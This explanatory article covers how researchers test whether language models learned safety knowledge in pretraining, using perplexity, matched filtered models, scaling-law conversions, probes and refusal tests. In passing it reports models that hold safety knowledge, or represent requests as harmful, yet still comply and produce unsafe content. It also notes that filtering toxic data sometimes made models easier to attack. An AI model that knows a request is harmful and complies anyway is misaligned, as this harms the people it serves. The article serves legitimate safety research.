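# Testing whether a language model learned safety knowledge in pretraining: perplexity, sparse probes and refusal tests

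## What counts as safety knowledge learned in pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on web pages, books, code and other documents. Later stages, called post-training, turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Pretraining text contains dangerous information as well as warnings, safety advice and examples of people declining to help with something harmful. A model may learn any of these. Researchers have several tests to find out which it learned, and the tests measure different things.

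The units of prediction are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving every candidate a probability. In their illustration, after the words "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During pretraining the model makes a prediction like this at every position in the text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that in fact came next. The usual penalty for one prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability:

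$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

If the text continues with "all", the penalty is 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is 2.53.

Pretraining has no separate step for facts or values. The model learns whatever lowers its prediction loss. Jurafsky and Martin give two example sentences. A model can pick up some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2", and after enough repetitions it can pick up a biased association from a sentence about a professor that continues with "he".

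The network at the end of pretraining is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It will often answer a question, because answers tend to follow questions in the training documents, but it may also produce a second question or the rest of an imaginary forum thread. Post-training then adds instruction tuning (training on many instructions paired with good responses) and usually some explicit training in refusal, which makes it harder to tell what pretraining contributed. For example, Beam's developer filtered harmful content out of the pretraining text and also trained a dedicated safety model, whose behaviour it merged into the final one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the finished Beam declines a request, we can't tell from the refusal alone which of these measures produced it. Tests of what pretraining contributed are therefore cleanest on the base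 model.

### Knowledge and propensity

Somebody cleaning a bathroom might ask whether they can add glass cleaner to bleach. This isn't safe, because some glass cleaners contain ammonia, which reacts with bleach to form toxic gases called chloramines. Other glass cleaners, and vinegar, contain acids that release chlorine gas when mixed with bleach. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* lists coughing, shortness of breath and fluid in the lungs among the effects of chloramines, and advises against mixing bleach with any other cleaner.

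Hazardous knowledge means facts and methods that could help someone cause harm, in this case which products react and what they give off. Protective knowledge means knowing what is dangerous, why, and how to respond carefully. Here that includes knowing that glass cleaner may contain ammonia, that the person asking probably just wants a clean floor, and that a good reply warns them and suggests using one product alone. Propensity is what the model tends to do when asked. It might warn the person, supply a mixing ratio, or refuse to discuss cleaning products at all. The last is an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

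For cleaning products, hazardous and protective knowledge overlap almost completely. Someone can use the sentence "bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas" to make the gas or to avoid making it, so a developer who deleted every document containing it would remove the warning along with the hazard. The overlap is probably smaller in a field like virology, where the details of a laboratory method help someone carry it out but do little to help anyone recognize that it is dangerous.

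Knowledge and propensity are easier to separate. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains. *PropensityBench* (2025) plotted models' propensity for unsafe behaviour against their scores on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general ability, and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, which ranked very high on ability, was much less prone to unsafe behaviour than most of the models ranked above it.

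The gap can also occur within a single model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts it as an unsafe propensity when a model makes statements that contradict its own stored knowledge. *R1-ACT* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had sufficient safety knowledge by the paper's tests but still generated unsafe content. Adding a short prompt before each request to call up this knowledge made this less common. This is decent evidence that ignorance was not the cause, though the prompt might also have worked by signaling that the experimenter expected a refusal.

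The distinction between precise facts and propensities affects what a developer can achieve by removing text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because only a small subset of documents teaches them. A propensity such as toxicity, or a readiness to attempt harmful requests, doesn't require precise facts, and they speculate that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their own success with other experiments in which filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

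### Four things a test may detect

| What the model does | Usual test | In the cleaning example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the domain's text | Perplexity | Gives high probability to the words of a health department's page on bleach |
| Recalls the domain's facts | Likelihood of correct answers | Rates "chloramines" above "nitrogen" as the gas from bleach and ammonia |
| Represents the difference between safe and unsafe content | Linear or sparse probe | Has internal states that reliably separate "mix vinegar with bleach" from "mix vinegar with water" |
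| Acts on the difference | Refusal test | Warns against vinegar with bleach, and helps with vinegar and water |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, averaged over all its tokens. To test recall, researchers often use cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to several candidate answers without showing it the list. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, without changing the model. A sparse probe can use only a few of those numbers. Refusal tests examine the model's replies. In the few-shot version, researchers first show the model a few refusals, in the prompt or in training, and then measure whether it refuses new requests of the same kind.

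A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Most of the tokens in a paragraph about cleaning products are ordinary English, so a model can predict the paragraph well on average and still miss the one word that names the toxic gas. A model that completes "bleach and ammonia produce" correctly, because the phrase appeared thousands of times in its training data, may still fail to apply that knowledge to a question that mentions glass cleaner but not ammonia.

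A model can also have one of the four without the more basic ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A linear probe could still tell medical from non-medical tokens in those models almost as well as in a model trained on unfiltered data. A model can evidently encode what a text is about while lacking the facts. Similarly, a model that refuses every request containing the word "bleach" would pass a poorly designed refusal test with hardly any protective knowledge.

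The step from representing a danger to acting on it has been tested most directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of three chat models at two places in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the formatting, the states grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a good score from a probe at the end of the instruction doesn't show that the model will refuse. Because these models had all been through post-training, the result cannot show what pretraining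 alone produces.

A second experiment, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports the same point with base models. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding safety text from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, in which case the model saw only safe documents. The safety text included refusals and rewritten versions of harmful documents that kept the subject matter and explained the risk. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a tag into harmful passages. Probes separated safe from unsafe text best in the tagged models that had received safety text from the start. Under ordinary sampling, however, the base models that received it from 20% or 60% onward completed harmful prompts least often, and the model that had seen only safe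 documents was the least safe. Selecting a model by probe score would therefore have led to a different choice than selecting one by its completions.

### Where the knowledge came from

A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about household chemicals may have read safety pages, chemistry textbooks from which the answers follow, or the test questions themselves. It may also have learned some of the answers in post-training, or be good at guessing. The score does not distinguish these cases, so deleting the safety pages from the pretraining data might change it a great deal or not at all.

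The researcher wants to know what the same model would have scored without the text in question. The nearest practical substitute is the score of a matched model, which is trained the same way except for one change in the pretraining data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the biothreat experiment, explains that causal claims about the filter are justified because the models had identical parameter counts and training settings and differed only in their dataset.

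The filtered and unfiltered models need to train on the same amount of text, because a model that trains on less may do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore let their filtered models repeat a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The timing experiment has a related weakness, because a model that starts on safety text earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, since safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text. That seems right, but the separate effect of timing is still hard to estimate.

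Even a well-matched pair can differ in general quality, and this is what control domains are for. If a filter targets household chemical hazards (the forget domain), the researcher also tests subjects that it ought to leave intact (the retain domain). A nearby subject such as general chemistry shows whether the filter cut too widely, and a distant one such as history shows whether the model got worse at everything. Writing $S$ for a score, $F$ for the forget domain and $R$ for the retain domain, the loss specific to the target is

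$$D = (S^{F}_{\text{unfiltered}} - S^{F}_{\text{filtered}}) - (S^{R}_{\text{unfiltered}} - S^{R}_{\text{filtered}})$$

In an invented example, if accuracy on household hazards falls from 62% to 35% and accuracy on general chemistry falls from 60% to 57%, then $D = 27 - 3 = 24$ percentage points. $D$ is a rough measure because a score already close to chance has little room to fall, and some of the loss in general chemistry may be a real effect of the filter, which the subtraction removes. It is therefore better to look at both drops as well as $D$.

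Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved partway through training, takes less compute than training a second model from scratch. In the timing experiment, if a model starts on safety text 20% of the way through training, a checkpoint saved at that point, after 120 billion tokens, would give a baseline from before any of the safety text. But the finished model has also processed another 480 billion tokens of other text, and would probably have improved on many tests regardless. Control domains are therefore even more necessary with a checkpoint than with a matched model, and even with them the comparison can't separate the effect of the safety text from that of the other text in the same period.

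### Two reasons for testing

One reason to run these tests is to check that filtering the pretraining data removed knowledge. A low score is the desired result, but a small model or a confusing question format can also produce one, so the score is evidence of removal only if an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data passes the same test. The test also measures only what the model has stored. EleutherAI reports that filtered models that scored near chance from memory did much better when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search engine may be nearly as informative as an unfiltered one.

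The other reason to test is to check whether the model learned safety text that was added to its pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added rewritten harmful documents, refusals and moral lessons to a pretraining corpus, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic documents into an existing mix to improve a model's alignment. Here developers want a high score, and the risk is that the test is too easy. A model trained on a thousand generated pages about bleach and ammonia will predict another such page well, and may repeat the warning word for word. A better test would ask about bleach and toilet bowl cleaner, which can contain acid, in wording that the added pages never used.

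A developer may well both filter a corpus and add text to it. Comparing the resulting model with one trained on the original corpus gives the combined effect of the two changes. Separating the effects requires at least a third model, trained with only the filter or only the added text. Testing whether the filter made the added text harder to learn requires both of these models, for four in total.

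## Measuring perplexity on text from one domain

Perplexity takes the least work of the four tests. It needs only some text from the domain and the probabilities the model gives to that text's tokens, with no questions, answer key or judge. It also works on small models. Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on their smaller models, but even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the scores to show whether the filter had any effect, so they relied on loss at those sizes.

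### The formulas

Cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative-log penalties from the previous section. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats:

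$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. In bits, the penalties are 1, 2, 1 and 3, which average 1.75 bits per token (1.21 nats). The perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, or 3.36. A model that spread its probability evenly over $N$ tokens at every step would have a perplexity of $N$, so this model did as well on average as one that spread it over 3.36 tokens. A single token with a very low probability can raise the perplexity a lot. If the last probability had been 0.001, the perplexity would have been about 11.

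Both quantities are averages per token, and this causes trouble when two models have different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Say the four tokens above cover 16 characters of plain English, and a second model's tokenizer cuts the same 16 characters into six tokens, on which the second model also incurs 7 bits in total. The two models give the passage exactly the same probability, 1 in 128. But the second model's average is 1.17 bits per token and its perplexity 2.24, which looks much better than 3.36 only because the divisor is larger. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text itself:

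$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times T}{B \ln 2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes in the text, and a plain English character takes one byte. Both models score $7/16$, or 0.44.

Bits per byte doesn't fully correct for differences between tokenizers, according to Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. A model's vocabulary also determines which token sequences it can produce, so they prefer to train every model with the same vocabulary and use bits per byte only where that is impossible. Matched models share a tokenizer, so a researcher can compare their perplexities directly. The researcher needs bits per byte when the comparison includes someone else's published model.

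### Collecting and cleaning the text

In the household chemicals example, the test text might be a few hundred safety pages that none of the models trained on. The Paloma benchmark is a rough guide to how much text is enough. Magnusson and colleagues, who built it, found that the variance of a perplexity estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, and settled on about 100,000 tokens for each domain.

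The researcher then removes duplicates and any overlap with the training text. A page that appears ten times would otherwise count ten times in the average. Magnusson and colleagues removed overlap for Paloma by deleting every training document that contained a paragraph exactly matching one in the test set. They ignored very short paragraphs, which could match by coincidence. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so some overlap probably remains.

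Overlap between the test set and the original corpus is a bigger problem than usual in a test of filtering. If a safety page is in both, only the unfiltered model has trained on it, because the filter removed it from the other model's data. The gap between their losses then includes the unfiltered model's memory of particular sentences, so the filter appears to have removed more general knowledge of the subject than it did.

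Off-topic tokens, such as phone numbers and ordinary English, also affect the average loss. In the Paloma tests, about 5% of the strings in the vocabulary, mostly very common ones, accounted for roughly half of the total loss. The average over a page about bleach therefore depends heavily on words unrelated to bleach. To fix this, testers can label the tokens that belong to the subject and average only over those. It seems best to keep the other tokens in the input, because the model would otherwise have to predict the remaining words from broken sentences. Even with this change, a low loss doesn't prove that the model knows the facts.

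Finally, the researcher prepares text for the two control domains, here general chemistry and history. It should match the target text in format, length and writing quality. Paloma includes posts from several fringe internet communities, and perplexity on them closely followed document length. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity, while long threads of joined posts from the message board 4chan had low perplexity, because a longer text gives the model more context for each prediction. Someone who overlooked the difference in length might have concluded that the model knew 4chan better.

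The format of a text can greatly affect a model's perplexity on it. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of one billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus, and tested them on 546 domains of English text and computer code. The model trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on papers from the arXiv repository, although the two sets overlap in subject. The arXiv set contained large amounts of LaTeX, a typesetting code, and the cleaning of C4 may have left the model with hardly any exposure to it. The perplexity of 391,171 is therefore not a measure of how much science the model knew.

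In the same experiment, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains between 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, and a model trained on mC4, a similar web collection, got worse on 43. One of those 43 involved discussion of dating and sexuality. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a content filter had blocked terms common in such discussion, though they didn't train a model without the filter to check. The models were small even for 2023, but it is still true that perplexity over mixed text can improve while fit to one subject gets worse, and only a test set for that subject will reveal it.

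### Comparing matched models

The difference of differences from the previous section carries over to loss with the signs reversed, because a model that has lost knowledge has a higher loss:

$$D_L = (L^{F}_{\text{filtered}} - L^{F}_{\text{unfiltered}}) - (L^{R}_{\text{filtered}} - L^{R}_{\text{unfiltered}})$$

In an invented example, filtering raises the loss on household hazards from 2.50 to 2.90 nats, on general chemistry from 2.60 to 2.68, and on history from 2.70 to 2.71. $D_L$ is then 0.32 against chemistry and 0.39 against history. The filter mostly affected household hazards, as intended. It slightly worsened the model's predictions on chemistry and left the model otherwise about as good as before.

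The subtraction should use losses, not perplexities. A rise of 0.1 nats in loss takes a perplexity of 10 to about 11.05 and a perplexity of 100 to about 110.5, so the same deterioration looks ten times larger in the harder domain. Both models should also process each document the same way, with long documents split at the same points. If the baseline is an earlier checkpoint instead of a matched model, part of the difference may come from the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Training procedures usually lower it towards the end of a run, and loss drops when they do. Magnusson and colleagues therefore advise comparing checkpoints only at the same fraction of their planned training.

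$D_L$ also has a weakness that better cleaning can't fix. Loss falls faster in some domains than in others as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used) increases. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. On one of their three corpora, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics exam questions, and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. On those trends, a filter that targeted no particular subject but did as much harm as halving the compute would raise the largest model's humanities loss by about 0.17 and its science loss by about 0.11. $D_L$ would then be 0.06, wrongly suggesting that the filter had targeted the humanities.

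One way around this is to compare models at equal retain loss, however much training each needed to reach it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they tried to remove biology knowledge from 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They plotted biology loss against loss on other subjects throughout each training run, so that high biology loss would not count as successful removal if the model was simply worse at everything. They plotted separate curves for general knowledge and for subjects close to biology.

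The right related control depends on the filter. Their weak filter deleted only the articles classified as biology, while their strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Those neighbouring subjects can't serve as an untouched control under the strict filter, but perplexity on them still measures what the model lost from the extra filtering.

### Filtering medicine out of web text

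Rathi and Radford used domain loss to compare several ways of filtering. They wanted to study dangerous knowledge but couldn't afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and biology as the neighbouring field whose knowledge the filtering should preserve. They defined medicine mostly by the topics of existing medical exams. The definition includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, childcare and health policy.

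The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving each size roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. Each size came in four versions:

- The baseline trained on the unfiltered text.
- For document filtering, a classifier marked whole documents as medical, and the researchers dropped them.
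- For loss masking, a second classifier marked individual tokens. The medical tokens stayed in the text as context, but the training procedure ignored the model's errors in predicting them.
- For token removal, the researchers masked the loss in the same way and also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model never processed the original word.

The reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents is that medical content is scattered. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% of them more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier marked 18% of documents for removal, but on average only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the researchers' labels. Filtering whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and leaves a lot of medical text in place.

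The researchers tested on PubMed articles as the medical text, bioRxiv articles (biology preprints) as the related control, and a mix of arXiv and PhilPapers articles as the distant control. They first used a large language model to remove documents that were in the wrong set, such as non-medical papers from PubMed. They then removed unrelated tokens with the same method they had used to label the training data for their token classifier.

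That last step makes the test more precise but also somewhat circular, because the filter and the test set share one definition of a medical token. If the labelling method regularly misses some way of writing about illness, the filter will tend to leave such passages in the training data and the cleaning will tend to remove them from the test. The model could then retain that knowledge without any effect on the measured loss. The definition is also noisy, since the token classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

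To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters at a range of strictness settings, discarding between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a higher biology loss. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, where one filter might look better on medicine simply because it was stricter. With both kinds of filter, stricter settings also raised the loss on the control domains.

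At the same filtering strictness, token filtering raised loss on medical text more than document filtering did at every model size. The filtered models still improved on medical text with more compute, but more slowly than the unfiltered baseline, so the gap widened as the models grew.

### From a loss gap to lost compute

It's hard to say whether an increase of 0.3 nats is large, so Rathi and Radford expressed each gap as an amount of training. They estimated how much they would have to cut an unfiltered model's training compute to make it equally bad at medical text. Held et al. and Shilov et al. use related comparisons.

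The conversion starts from a regularity known as a scaling law. Over a fair range, the baseline's loss falls as a power of its training compute $C$:

$$L_b(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The researchers train unfiltered models of several sizes to establish the line. They take a filtered model that used compute $C_f$ and reached loss $L_f$, find the point on the baseline's line with the same loss, and read off the compute $C_b$ at that point. The slowdown is the ratio of the two amounts:

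$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was about 7000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

These numbers sound enormous, and the reason is the exponent. Loss falls slowly with compute, so $\alpha$ is small and $1/\alpha$ is large. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ as an illustration. If the filtered model's loss is 10% higher than the baseline's, the slowdown is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. The factor is also very sensitive to the exponent:

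| Loss above the baseline | Slowdown if $\alpha = 0.05$ | Slowdown if $\alpha = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 38 times | 6.2 times |
| 50% | 3,300 times | 58 times |

With the exponent of 0.05, the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering corresponds to a loss about 19% higher, and the 7000-fold slowdown from token removal to a loss about 56% higher. The second increase is not small, but it is only about three times the first, while the slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. The true exponent for medical text may well be different, so a slowdown is best read alongside the losses it was calculated from.

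A second reason to treat 7000 as a rough figure is that it probably relies on extending the line beyond the models that define it. When researchers choose the amount of training text to suit the model's size, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest in the main series, which has 61 million parameters. A baseline with 7000 times less compute than the largest model would be smaller than any model in that series. The figure of 30 falls well within the range.

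Outside that range, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In the formula above, loss can fall towards zero, but text is never perfectly predictable, so many scaling laws include a floor that loss can't go below. For example, suppose the baseline's loss is 2.5, the filtered model's is 56% higher, and the floor is 1.5. A curve with that floor and the same slope at 2.5 gives a slowdown of about 1,100 times, while the formula above, a straight line on a log-log plot, gives 7,000. If the loss is only 10% higher, the choice of curve hardly matters, because the slowdowns are about 6.0 and 6.7 times. Held and colleagues warn that such estimates become unstable if the log-log relationship isn't close to a line or the range of sizes is too narrow.

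The conversion is still useful because it compares each domain with its own baseline curve, which accounts for some domains responding to compute faster than others. A filter that only wasted half the compute would show a twofold slowdown on every subject. The method can also measure side effects. Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative to filtering that confines what the model learns from biology text to a designated part of the network and then deletes that part. They report that it slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

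It also makes the trend with size easier to interpret. The filtered models' medical loss falls with compute at a smaller exponent than the baseline's, so the slowdown grows as a power of compute. If the exponents were 0.05 for the baseline and 0.04 for the filtered models, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by about 2.5. It is unknown whether this trend continues for models much larger than 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford say a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses.

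They used the same scale to study timing. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than masking from the start. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, that tenfold difference corresponds to a difference of about 12% in loss.

### When the filter acts on the loss itself

Rathi and Radford point out that cross-entropy loss somewhat favors loss masking, because masking acts directly on the quantity being measured. The model is never trained to predict medical words, so its loss on them is almost certain to be high, even if it has learned a fair amount about medicine from seeing those words as context. Token removal uses the same masking and also replaces medical words with placeholders during training, so its models are at a further disadvantage when the test input contains the real words. This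 problem most affects the comparison between token and document filtering. Because of it, the researchers also tested their largest models on exam questions and written answers, where the filtered models again did much worse than the baseline.

Shilov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in an experiment that aimed to remove Spanish, using children's stories in English and Spanish. A model can have a very high loss on Spanish just because it gives all Spanish words a tiny probability. So before measuring the loss, they trained a bias on the model's raw token scores to correct for words the model had only learned not to produce. In the Wikipedia experiment, they also measured the loss on each token and found that it had risen broadly across biology tokens, not just on a few extreme ones. Both checks would be useful for a token-filtered model and require no new pretraining.

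Another check is to train the model further on the forbidden subject and measure how fast its loss falls. Both teams did this and included models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on the target text. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model at 1.8 billion parameters got back to the baseline's loss with one-thirteenth as many tokens of medical text as the token-removal model needed, and a third as many as the loss-masked model. It had started with about three times the medical loss of the token-removal model, so loss alone would have suggested that it had forgotten far more. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, where the RMU model recovered after 13 million tokens and the models trained on filtered text recovered after 85 million (weak filter) and 92 million (strict filter).

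Despite its very high loss, the RMU model had evidently kept most of the relevant knowledge. The token-filtered models recovered more slowly, which is good evidence that their high loss was not just an artefact of masking. However, the loss-masked models recovered several times faster than those trained with token removal, so some of the medical knowledge that loss masking appears to remove may still be in the model.

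## When low perplexity is not knowledge

Take a 100-token passage about household chemicals in which five tokens carry the facts, such as the name of the gas, and the other 95 are ordinary English. Suppose three models give those tokens the following probabilities:

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Fact tokens | Perplexity on the passage | Perplexity on the fact tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
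| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.01 | 2.05 | 100 |

Model C lacks the facts, but its perplexity is within about 2% of model A's. C's loss is 3.91 nats higher than A's on each fact token and only 0.18 nats lower on each ordinary token, but there are 19 times as many ordinary tokens. If C gave ordinary tokens a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.6, its perplexity would be lower than A's. Model B gives every fact token a probability close to 1, yet its perplexity is only 3% lower than A's.

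This dilution matters most when the models differ in general quality, as A and C do. Matched models should predict ordinary English about equally well, so those tokens mostly cancel out. If a filter lowered the probability of the fact tokens from 0.5 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 0.05 × 3.91, or about 0.20 nats, which is easy to detect. But a filter that left the facts alone and made the model slightly worse at the style of safety pages, by 0.21 nats per ordinary token, would produce the same gap, so the average loss can't distinguish the two cases.

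### Confident mistakes

Mistakes can also vanish from the average entirely. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task in which a model receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it. They assume the following:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. Its method of encoding the tokens' positions must also meet a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do.
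- The model always outputs the more probable bit, and no bit ever gets a probability of exactly zero.
- There is some infinite string of which the model can copy every opening stretch, however long. At each step it gives the correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than one half.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, a model of this kind makes almost the same predictions for both. If the model correctly copies a string of $N$ bits and one bit is then flipped, the predictions barely change when $N$ is large, so the model outputs the original bit instead of the flipped one. The loss from that mistake is finite because no probability is zero, and averaging divides it by $N$. For long enough strings, the average loss on a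 string the model copies wrongly is therefore less than $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ plus any fixed positive margin. If the model is completely certain ($\gamma = 0$), the average loss on these strings tends to zero.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct value of every bit in a 1,000-bit string except one, where it assigns the correct value 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010 without that mistake.

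Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an openly available language model. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two strings' perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break too early.

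Their other argument doesn't depend on long texts. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence $c$ every time and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its loss is

$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Here are three invented models of this kind:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 2.01 |

The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity because its confidence matches its accuracy. The 90% accurate model has too little confidence in its answers. Each mistake adds 4.61 nats to the 85% model's total loss, so that model would need an accuracy of about 89% to reach a perplexity of 1.65. A researcher who selected by perplexity would choose the model that answers the fewest questions correctly.

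To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), lower loss tended to go with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. This is somewhat worrying for tests of filtering, since the forget domain is by design unlike anything the filtered model trained on. However, this is only one artificial task, and being unfamiliar with a subject is different from being unfamiliar with longer strings.

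The theorem also proves only that certain strings exist, each differing by one bit from a string the model copies well. It gives no estimate of how common similar cases are in ordinary text. An average over hundreds of safety pages includes many facts in many contexts, so only a systematic pattern of such failures could hide a real loss of knowledge. The theorem therefore doesn't justify dismissing the large gaps in medical loss that Rathi and Radford measured, though it is a reason not to infer from a low average that the model gets a particular fact right.

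### Scoring only the tokens that matter

Averaging the loss over the fact tokens alone avoids dilution, and gives 0.69 nats for model A and 4.61 for model C. The researcher should choose the tokens before looking at any losses, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the ones that give the expected result. A technical term should count only the first time it appears. If a page names chloramines in its title, a model can predict the word further down by copying it, so later mentions don't test what the model has stored.

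Fang and colleagues' LongPPL chooses key tokens automatically, by comparing the model's predictions with a long and a short context. Veličković and colleagues think such a metric might avoid the smoothing in their theorem, but it would still penalise a confident model, as in the yes-or-no example. LongPPL is also designed to find tokens that depend on distant text, and these may not be the ones that depend on stored facts.

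A minimal pair is a more controlled test. It uses two sentences that differ in one word, here a word that matters for safety. Suppose a model continues "Mixing bleach with ammonia produces a gas that is" with "toxic" at a probability of 0.20 and "harmless" at 0.01. The log ratio is $\ln 20$, or 3.00, but "toxic" may simply be a likely word after any mention of mixing chemicals. To control for this, the same two words can be compared after "Mixing baking soda with vinegar produces a gas that is", since that gas is carbon dioxide, which is harmless in kitchen quantities. If the probabilities there are 0.12 and 0.01, the model wrongly favors "toxic", with a log ratio of 2.48. Only 0.51 of the original 3.00 then depends on which products the sentence names.

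A model may favour the correct member of a pair because of words other than the one that matters. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the base versions of four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Mistral 0.3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). It used five sets of pairs, none about safety: pronoun agreement ("Katherine can't help herself" or "himself"), verbs that need a living subject, ambiguous sentences, stereotypes, and a sanity check with one real word among nonsense words.

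Each prompt contained both sentences of a pair, each with a label, and the incorrect version swapped the sentences. A model passed an item if the correct version had the lower perplexity. The researchers then summed the absolute changes in perplexity over all tokens and calculated the share that fell on the pivotal words, which distinguish the two sentences. After adjusting for the contribution of a typical token, they found that the pivotal words accounted for at most about half of the shift on the grammar and stereotype pairs. On the ambiguous sentences, the pivotal words accounted for most and sometimes all of the shift, although the paper's abstract says that they never fully explain it. In the stereotype pairs, some of the change fell on the full stop at the end of the sentence. A model's pass rate was unrelated to the share of the change that fell on the pivotal words.

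I would not read too much into the figure of one half, for a reason to do with the arithmetic.

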